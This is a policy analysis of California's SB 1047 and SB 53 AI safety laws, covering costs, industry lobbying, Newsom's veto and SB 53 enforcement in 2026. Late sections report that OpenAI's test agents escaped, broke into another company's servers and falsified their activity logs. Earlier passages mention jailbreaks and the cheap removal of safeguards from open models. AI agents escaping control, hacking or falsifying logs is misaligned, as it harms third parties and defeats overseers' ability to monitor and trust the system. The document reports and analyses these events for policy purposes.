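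Developers probably stood to lose more from damages than from the fine. The Attorney General could recover damages, including punitive damages, and the bill capped neither. Where the bill defined a critical harm by its cost, the threshold was $500 million, fifty times the maximum fine for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train.

### Estimates of the total cost

The policy committees that analysed the bill did not estimate its cost to developers in dollars. The Assembly privacy committee called the requirements "not onerous" and denied that they would create exorbitant costs for start-ups.

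The analysis of SB 1047 gives no figure for the cost to the state, recording only that the bill was "keyed fiscal", the legislature's label for a bill that affects public finances. Later estimates for other measures give a rough idea. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 put the Justice Department's costs in the low millions of dollars a year. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed commission to oversee frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions. Dropping the Frontier Model Division therefore probably made SB 1047 cheaper to run. It also removed the developer fees that would have funded the division, leaving taxpayers to cover the remaining cost.

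Opponents had their own study, Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which appeared on a CalChamber website three days before the committee vote. It concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industry would close or leave. It did not estimate hours, fees or damages, and it conceded that the loss was difficult to quantify. Instead, it measured the size of the industry that California might lose, citing 111,259 jobs and $24 billion in yearly wages. But those figures cover a statistical category that includes research across engineering and the physical and life sciences, so they are a poor measure of frontier AI. The study also misstated the growth of California's capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32% instead of 132%.

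Encina Advisors' points about uncertainty were better supported. They repeated an investor's question about which expenses counted toward the $100 million. The bill counted only computing power, which excluded salaries and data, but it did not say whether to include earlier training runs. They also warned that developers might not be able to affirm that no unreasonable risk existed, because researchers had found an attack that got around the safeguards of various models, including ChatGPT and Claude.

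### Why reasonable care is hard to price

Besides the listed duties, the bill required developers to take reasonable care over "other appropriate measures" to prevent unreasonable risk. The cost of this requirement can't be estimated with the hours method, which works only for known tasks. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety framework, how faithfully the developer followed it, how rigorously the developer investigated risks and how the framework compared with those of similar developers, but none of these factors would have been conclusive. Because of the comparison with similar developers, the cost could have risen without any change in the law. If one company had doubled its testing, its competitors might have had to do the same to appear careful.

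The cost of liability depends on how likely a disaster is and how much of the damage the developer would have to pay. Suppose a model contributed to a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage and a court charged all of it to the developer. If the chance of this were one in 10,000 each year, the expected cost would be $50,000 a year, rising to $5 million if the chance were one in 100. Nobody had the data to choose between those figures, because no critical harm had yet occurred. Developers could already face lawsuits under tort law, so only the liability that SB 1047 added should count as a cost of the bill.

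Possible misuse by other people made the estimate harder still. The bill gave the original developer duties concerning fine-tuned copies of its model until someone else's fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations, 30% of the computation needed for the smallest covered model. The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), and OpenAI's own statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or about 200,000 tokens. By those figures, 30% of GPT-4's training text would be about 20 million times the amount needed to start changing the model's behaviour.

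SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that shifted this liability to customers in exchange for access to the model. Companies that sell risky products often protect themselves with such terms. The requirement that the model "materially" enable the harm would have given the developer some protection. If the harm involved a cheaply altered copy, a court would have had to decide how much of the danger came from the original model and how much from the person who altered it.

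The August amendments may have accidentally narrowed this exposure. They added the $10 million floor to the definition of fine-tuned copies for which the original developer remained responsible. Read literally, that definition excluded any copy that cost less than $10 million to fine-tune, including the cheap alterations that worried the committee. A court might have rejected that reading, since the bill called for liberal interpretation and separately required developers to guard against unsafe modifications. Developers estimating their legal risk in September 2024 could not have known which reading would prevail.

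## How developers, investors and trade groups answered SB 1047

Legislators amended SB 1047 in August, partly in response to letters they had been receiving since June from companies the bill would have covered and from those companies' investors. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wrote before the amendments, while OpenAI and the main trade groups wrote after them. Some complaints were fair when made but out of date by the time Newsom had to decide on the bill.

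### Anthropic's two letters

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. The company had already applied its own safety framework to two product launches and called it "a reasonable burden" for any developer able to spend $100 million on training a model. It objected to letting the state judge the contents of a developer's framework and fine the developer before any harm occurred. Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's framework, but the first launch still exposed many ambiguities. The company argued that a new agency that had never built a frontier model could easily require the wrong things.

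The letter came with a long list of changes. The table sets the main ones against the final bill.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to another state agency |
| Before harm, act only against missing or ignored frameworks, false statements and imminent dangers | Limited fines even further, but allowed court orders for any violation |
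| Count the quality of a framework when judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Adopted |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Adopted the $10 million figure only |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the 72-hour deadline |
| Protect only employees who report false statements or breaches of the framework | Kept the wider protection, including for contractors |
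| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept it |

On August 21 Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It now thought the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks, though it was not certain, and expected "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". Its main remaining worry was that state rules for auditors might bring back the detailed standards legislators had just removed, because auditors would have to check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care.

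Because Anthropic was already doing much of the work, this is the best evidence in the correspondence of what the bill would have meant for a covered developer, but a poor guide to the burden on a developer without a framework. Anthropic noted that some companies had no framework and others were vague about theirs. It stood to gain from the bill, which would have made those competitors write one and be honest about it.

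### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft

OpenAI came out against the bill on the same day. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons of mass destruction were a national security matter and belonged with federal agencies, which had the expertise. It said states that tried to build their own expertise would compete for the same few specialists. It also argued that differing state laws would slow innovation and that engineers would leave California. The company was content for states to deal with narrower matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

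Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to who would enforce the developer's duties, with the state's Attorney General and a new state board overseeing safety frameworks. But it did not call any of those duties unworkable or say what they would cost.

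Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", CalMatters reported. Microsoft also sent a long letter. CalMatters noted that Google, Microsoft and Meta said little about the whistleblower protections. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote in June that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" (Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). This objection still applied to the final bill, under which the first audits were due a year before the state's binding rules for auditors.

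### Support from Musk and from laboratory employees

Elon Musk supported the bill, although his AI company, xAI, would probably have had to comply with it (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*). Employees of Meta, OpenAI and Google signed a letter in favour (Improve the News, *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter in Support of California AI*). In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), former OpenAI employees warned state leaders that the race to build more general systems could produce systems able to help make biological weapons.

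Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI as a governance researcher, told CalMatters that in 2022 Microsoft had offered an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the required approval. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. However, the bill almost certainly would not have covered the model. Its threshold was 10^26 training operations, and Wiener said in July 2024 that no publicly released model had reached that level. The case does support Kokotajlo's broader point that a company may not follow its own procedures when money and reputation are at stake.

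Laboratory employees were divided over the bill. In an *Open Letter*, opponents asked Newsom to veto it. The letter listed 228 signatures, including some from staff at Meta, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Most of the others were from founders, investors and academics, and at least four people are listed twice.

### Investors and trade groups

More than 140 start-up founders signed Y Combinator's letter in June. The version in Geek News Central's *'Little Tech' Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024) places responsibility for misuse on the people who abuse a model. On August 2 a16z (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener fourteen pages of mostly legal argument. It also ran a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives (Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*).

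Two business coalitions and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Newsom after the amendments. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, gathered eight signatories for its letter in August, including the trade association NetChoice (2024) and the R Street Institute, a think tank. On September 6 the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto on behalf of fourteen organisations, including CCIA, TechNet and the National Venture Capital Association.

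Both coalitions argued that the law should punish people who misuse AI, not regulate how models are built. They also considered the bill unnecessary. The Chamber of Progress group called the harms theoretical, while the U.S. Chamber and CalChamber pointed to federal work already begun under President Biden's executive order. But Wiener warned, according to CalMatters, that the Republican platform promised to repeal the order. President Trump repealed it the following January.

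Some objections were more technical. The $100 million threshold depended on the "average market price" of cloud computing, which Chamber of Progress said nobody could determine because large customers negotiate their own discounts. That is a real difficulty, but the bill let developers make their own reasonable estimate. a16z feared that competitors could obtain confidential safety documents through public records requests. The final bill exempted safety frameworks and audit reports from such requests.

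### The missing cost figures

The letters contain very few estimates of what compliance would cost. Chamber of Progress and its partners wrote of "burdensome compliance costs" and CalChamber of "high compliance costs". An earlier coalition letter posted by R Street called compliance "expensive and time consuming". a16z said that start-ups would have to hire expensive outside lawyers but did not estimate their fees. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a figure, and the U.S. Chamber's only dollar amount was a consultancy's forecast of what AI would add to the economy.

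Anthropic came closest to providing useful data when it said its framework had taken months of executive time. If it had given the number of hours, legislators could have used the standard formula to estimate roughly what the bill's central duty would cost.

CalChamber put one loss at "tens of millions of dollars" in future state tax revenue but showed no calculation. In the study that had appeared on CalChamber's own website, Encina Advisors estimated that the research industries it counted paid about $1.86 billion a year in state income tax. Even a $90 million loss would be less than 5% of that. The comparison is loose because those industries include far more than AI, but a loss of that size does not suggest that much of an industry is about to leave.

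### Start-ups and the $100 million threshold

a16z argued that the bill would burden start-ups in spite of its threshold. Several of the companies it funded had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. It also wrote that the bill covered fine-tuning at any price, that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law, and that at least three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

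Much of this is wrong about what the bill said. The $100 million was the cost of the computation for a single model, and a company may raise that much without spending it all on one training run. A person who modified somebody else's model became its developer only by fine-tuning it with more computation than the threshold. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) attributes a16z's claim to a misunderstanding of how the bill defined "developer". The three models, which included Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4, had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations for their entire training, but the threshold counted only the computation spent on fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and no public model was.

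a16z was right that the July text set no minimum price for fine-tuning. Legislators added the $10 million floor in August. It was also right that the computation thresholds would soon catch more models. The firm cited growth of 4.1 times a year, at which a developer using 3 × 10^25 operations would reach 10^26 in about ten months. But the price floor applied as well, and it rose with inflation, so cheaper computing would not have brought small companies under the bill.

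Wiener (2024) also overstated his case, writing in his reply to the two investment firms that start-ups were not covered. The bill had no exemption for them, and a start-up that spent more than $100 million on one training run would have had to comply like any other company. Very few start-ups could have spent that much. The risk to the rest was indirect, since larger companies might have released fewer of the models that start-ups build on.

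### Liability for other people's misuse

CalChamber told Newsom that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability" and held the original developer liable for any harm from a model derived from its own. Under the final bill, however, a developer broke the central duty only by failing to take reasonable care, and the model had to cause or materially enable the harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also excluded harm from software combined with a model unless the model materially contributed to the harm. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* listed a series of such conditions and stressed that a developer would owe damages only if all of them were met.

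CalChamber also complained that the bill's definition of critical harm included automated phishing campaigns, in which software sends deceptive messages to steal passwords. Such a campaign could have counted only if it did damage on the same scale as the bill's other critical harms.

The trade groups objected, more basically, that toolmakers should not be held responsible for what criminals do with their tools. Anthropic replied in July that a laptop manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help. It argued that a developer that neglects to do so has itself contributed to the harm. This argument is persuasive for models that stay on the developer's servers, but weaker for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the training.

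a16z had a stronger case than Wiener on whether the bill created new liability. Wiener had written in his letter that the state could sue only if a developer neglected testing or safeguards and a catastrophe followed. The July 3 version of the bill, printed two days later, let the state fine a developer for any violation, even if no harm resulted. a16z added that ordinary negligence law often bars claims for purely financial loss when a contract governs the relationship, as it usually does with software. The August amendments later narrowed the state's power to fine developers.

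Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, signed the veto letter and added an objection about reasonable care that fully applied to the bill's final text. He argued that if courts judge a developer by what similar developers do, the safest course is to copy everyone else, and a company that tries a new safety method takes on a legal risk. The bill did tell courts to make that comparison, but the comparison could equally have pushed developers to match a rival's stricter testing.

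### Open models

Many of the fiercest opponents wanted to protect open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. One worry was the bill's shutdown duty, which no developer could carry out on downloaded copies. Wiener said in July that an amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. a16z disagreed, pointing out that the condition that the developer control the model applied to altered and unaltered copies but not to "a covered model" itself. Brookings also found the wording ambiguous. Legislators resolved the ambiguity in August by extending the condition to covered models, but CalChamber still listed the shutdown duty among its objections in September.

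Liability remained a problem for open releases. According to Brookings, a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have decided that releasing a dangerous model openly was careless in itself. Meta, the largest American publisher of open models, argued that developers would hold back because they feared liability for every use of their work. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which support open development, shared the bill's aims but asked Wiener for changes to avoid harming the open-source community.

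Supporters could reply that a developer that carelessly releases something dangerous already risks a tort lawsuit, so the bill would have added less than it seemed. But a new public enforcer able to seek uncapped damages would surely have made a company's lawyers more cautious, and opponents were right that the bill would have discouraged some releases. They were wrong to describe this as the end of open AI, because the bill would have affected only open models that were large enough to be covered and dangerous enough to pose an unreasonable risk.

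Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, told CalMatters that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. But by a ranking method he had helped devise, three of the six best open models already came from China, so American developers faced strong competition with or without the bill.

### Prison

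Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim came from the yearly compliance statement, which the bill then required developers to sign under penalty of perjury. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California, as Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* pointed out. From the New World's *Block SB 1047*, an article opposing the bill, quotes a Senate committee's estimate that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on extra incarceration.

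Perjury means knowingly making a false statement. Wiener answered that honest mistakes, wrong predictions about a model and harm from its use are not perjury. Brookings agreed, adding that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win them. Y Combinator's claim was therefore false. a16z had been more accurate in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, saying that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the state could mean jail.

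In its August letter, a16z made a more careful argument about the same clause. It said executives would have to swear to matters of judgement, such as how much harm a model might cause. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, so the statements would become less informative. This is plausible, and it would also have added to the cost of the disclosures. The argument holds even if no one would have gone to prison. Removing the penalty of perjury in August ended the dispute over jail and probably weakened the incentive to pad the statements, though civil penalties for lying remained.

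### Leaving California

OpenAI, a16z, Y Combinator, CalChamber and Encina Advisors predicted that the bill would drive people, companies or investment out of California. Wiener replied that moving would achieve nothing, because the law would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. California's privacy law, passed in 2018, worked the same way. Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator that, before that law passed, people in technology had said everyone would leave, but that they had not left.

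The bill's text was less clear than Wiener suggested. a16z objected that it required no connection with California, and the final definition of a developer did not mention the state. The firm saw this as grounds for a constitutional challenge. It also argued that developers could avoid the law by leaving California. These arguments are in tension, since a law that reached developers everywhere would give them no reason to move.

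A company could more plausibly have stayed where it was and withheld its models from Californians. Representative Zoe Lofgren raised this possibility in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), noting that Meta had recently decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of European rules. Wiener's reply about headquarters does not address this possibility. But giving up California's customers would have been a large sacrifice to avoid duties that Anthropic considered manageable.

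At least one company, the start-up Nous Research, said it had begun moving its corporate offices out of California because of the bill. Its founder, Jeffrey Quesnelle, wrote this beneath the veto letter in September. Newsom's veto removed that reason within weeks, so later decisions to stay or go are little evidence of what SB 1047 would have done. Nor are a16z's own examples, because Apple's new campus in North Carolina and the departures of HP and Tesla for Texas dated from 2020 and 2021, well before Wiener introduced the bill. The prediction that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California remains untested, and the law that California passed in 2025 can test only a weaker form of it because that law is milder.

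### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting mainly to its scope (Newsom, 2024). He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

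CalChamber had made the same complaint about using computation and cost to measure danger. Newsom's interest in where a system is used resembles the industry's preference for regulating uses over development. He also warned that the bill might curtail innovation.

He disagreed with the industry about almost everything else. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. This contradicted OpenAI's case for leaving the regulation of frontier models to the federal government and Chamber of Progress's dismissal of the harms as theoretical. He did not endorse the industry's claims about prison, open models or companies leaving, and he did not mention compliance costs.

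Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because he thought its thresholds covered too few companies, whereas a16z had opposed them because they might cover too many. A bill that met his objection by covering smaller models in sensitive uses would have applied to many of the start-ups that signed Y Combinator's letter.

Newsom was also unfair to the bill when he wrote that it applied stringent standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill's duties concerned catastrophic harm from the model as a whole, and a developer would not have had to meet them again for each simple task the model performed.

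The legislature could have overridden Newsom's veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but overrides are very rare in California. Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of massive corporations. On the same day, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state write workable rules and promised to return to the subject with legislators in the next session.

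## California's SB 53 and its first year

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a milder law by the same author. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious accidents to the state, but it sets no standard for how safe a model must be. It took effect in January 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into another company's servers. California's emergency office concluded that the law did not require a report.

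### The California Report and "trust but verify"

The experts Newsom enlisted after the veto published the California Report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. Bommasani and colleagues wrote the report and based its principles on "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they know their models best, but requires them to disclose evidence so that officials can check whether the practices exist and work.

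*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out the main recommendations of the California Report. The report cited the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, as a reason to make developers disclose their internal risk assessments. It favoured independent evaluation of models and an incident reporting system that is mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It also identified a gap in whistleblower law, because most existing protections cover people who report illegal acts, and a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

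Wiener expanded SB 53 along these lines in July 2025, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The final text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. The Assembly committee stressed that the bill prescribes no standards for these documents.

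The developer must then follow its framework and make no materially misleading statement about doing so. This closes the gap that the California Report found, because a large developer now breaks the law if it violates its own safety policy. But SB 53 lets the developer change the policy, even to weaken it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute has warned that many frontier companies are quietly walking back their safety commitments.

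SB 53 depends much more on trusting developers than on verifying their compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's remark that the law "does a little, not enough." *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) is more favourable, calling the law a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

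### Comparison with SB 1047

SB 53 drops most of the duties that made SB 1047 costly or hard to price.

| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required before training | Required of large frontier developers |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Ability to switch off every copy the developer controls | None |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | None |
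| Cloud companies | Checks on customers able to train a covered model | None |
| Report on a new model | Signed statement to the state within 30 days | Public report by the day of release |
| Models in internal use | No use at unreasonable risk, with exceptions | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
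| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| When the state can fine | After harm or at an imminent threat | After a breach, with or without harm |

SB 53 imposes no duty of reasonable care, so developers do not have to guess what a court would consider careful enough to comply. The law also adds little to the risk of lawsuits they already face under tort law.

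The Assembly committee called SB 53's penalties "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. This is true of the amounts, since SB 53's $1 million cap is a tenth of what SB 1047 allowed for a first violation involving a $100 million model. But SB 53 gives the state more power to fine a developer before any harm has happened. The state can fine a developer for ignoring its own framework even if nobody was in danger, which SB 1047 would not have allowed.

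SB 53 and SB 1047 also cover different companies. Both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations, but SB 53 replaces SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold with the revenue threshold for large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. The committee's description of the penalties mentions only large developers, so smaller ones appear not to face fines if they fail to comply.

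SB 53 also settles part of the dispute over which computation counts. A developer must add the computation used in its later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to that of the original training run. The law is less clear about companies that fine-tune another developer's model, and trade groups asked for an explicit rule that the original developer is not responsible for such changes.

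### What legislators cut from SB 53

The bill had passed the Assembly committee 10 to 0 in a stronger form. Amendments made on September 5, 2025, less than a week before the committee's final hearing on the bill, removed much of the verification. The committee said the changes addressed opponents' concerns, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

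The largest loss from the bill was the independent audit requirement, which would have started in 2030. Developers would have paid a regular fee, and no other provision would have sent an outsider into the company to check whether it was following its framework. New York and Illinois have since made different choices about audits.

Legislators also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the fuller duties from $100 million to $500 million. They removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will send the legislature recommended changes each year from 2027.

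An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments of models in internal use. The final law instead has them send the state a confidential summary. This protects information that rivals or hackers could exploit, but it hides the assessments from outside researchers at the stage when, as the committee noted, the most serious risks may emerge.

The amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee pointed out that this excludes red-teamers and auditors, who are among the outsiders most likely to see a model behave dangerously. The protections also cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) criticised these limits in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. "Illusion" is a little too strong, since California's general whistleblower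 law already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. An engineer outside the safety team could rely on that law to report that a developer had broken its own safety framework, but perhaps not to report a danger the framework didn't mention.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Another of the September amendments restricted several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The California Legislature settled on four kinds:

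1. Someone gains "unauthorized access to" a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes about and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

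SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

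The first three kinds of incident therefore require that someone has already been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of even the most dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The harm requirement also weakens SB 53's 24-hour rule, which applies only to critical safety incidents. A developer that expects a disaster may have no duty under the rule to warn anyone before the first injury, unless its model has been deceiving it.

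Deception is thus the only reportable incident that does not require anyone to have been harmed, and it is easy to overlook. The California Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), omits it, describing the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion.

The omission mattered in August 2026, when legislators held a hearing on the OpenAI break-in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He was clearly right about the three kinds of incident that require harm, since no one has reported an injury or $1 billion of damage.

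It is less certain that the agents' deception met the definition. Later that month, the research group METR reported that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. They did this during an evaluation, but the evaluation tested hacking and was not designed to make them deceive OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. If it does not, the deception would meet the definition only if it showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a phrase the definition does not explain.

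Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right that the bill would have required a report, because it counted a critical failure of controls as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. But OpenAI could still have argued that the escape did not demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

The emergency office replied that the law is not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". This is a fair reason to have some threshold, since officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports may miss the important one, but it does not justify excluding near misses, which can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the break-in shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

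### How developers and trade groups responded

Anthropic supported SB 53 with fewer reservations than it had about SB 1047. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, it praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. It warned that without a law, competition could give companies growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

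OpenAI, Google and Meta are not on the committee's lists of supporters or opponents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as an earlier opponent. After the break-in, the company publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. The request carries some weight because OpenAI had just suffered the kind of incident the law failed to catch, although stricter reporting would also bind its competitors.

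The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet jointly opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They welcomed the September changes but argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's revenue, because small companies could also build dangerous models. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek and quoted the California Report's warning against general measures of company size. This is a reasonable criticism of the revenue threshold, but an unusual one from business groups, since acting on it would extend the fuller duties to smaller firms.

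They also called quarterly summaries unnecessary and feared that hackers or foreign governments would steal them from the state. They considered a $1 million penalty excessive for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes first. They wanted a more flexible deadline than 15 days, because a company may not know all the facts by then.

SB 53 addresses some of the groups' objections. A developer can propose another reasonable schedule for its summaries, and the state must limit access to staff who need the information. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. An incident report needs only a date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend the report later, so fifteen days should be enough to file it. Their objection about security was stronger, because a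 legal duty to restrict access does not stop a skilled attacker.

The committee also lists Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents but does not record their reasons. A year earlier, Chamber of Progress had dismissed the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent as theoretical. Y Combinator and a16z, which led the start-up campaign against that bill, are not on the list. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold spared start-ups most of the direct costs, though some investors still worried about indirect ones. A few start-ups, including Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, registered in support of SB 53.

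### What SB 53 costs a developer

The committee's analysis does not estimate what SB 53 costs a developer, and the passages it quotes from the trade groups' letter contain no figure. The law's recurring duties still give a rough idea of the work involved. Each year, a large frontier developer reviews its framework and normally sends the state four summaries. It also publishes a report with each new model and can include that report in the system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish at a release.

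If the four summaries took as long as BIS's quarterly reports would have taken each of fifteen companies, they would cost about $33,500 a year at a lawyer's wage. Even if SB 53's paperwork took one developer the 5,000 hours that BIS expected of the whole industry, a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold would spend only 0.1% of its revenue on it. Anthropic's letter suggests that the added cost is lower for developers that already did most of this work.

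The penalty is likely to deter companies from skipping the paperwork, because they would save little compared with the maximum fine of $1 million, which would pay for about 9,900 hours of a lawyer's time, or roughly five lawyers working full time for a year. Following the framework can cost much more, for example if it requires a company to postpone a launch until a safeguard is ready. A company at the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than a day, so the fine alone gives it little reason to accept a delay of weeks, though bad publicity and lawsuits might.

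### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

The state has not yet published a count of incident reports. From January 1, 2027, the law requires annual reports on incidents from the emergency office and on whistleblowers from the Attorney General. Both will combine and anonymise the cases, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which developers were involved.

Anyone can check a company's website to see whether it has published a framework, but it is much harder to find out whether the company follows it. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee and is responsible for overseeing the law, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Her remark does not show that developers were breaking the law.

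The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nolan wrote that a violation could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines, but the law caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove several. The group could make its accusation because OpenAI had made its commitments public, but only the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

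Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, after the summer's break-in, and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company, accusing it of endangering the public and obstructing his inquiry (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

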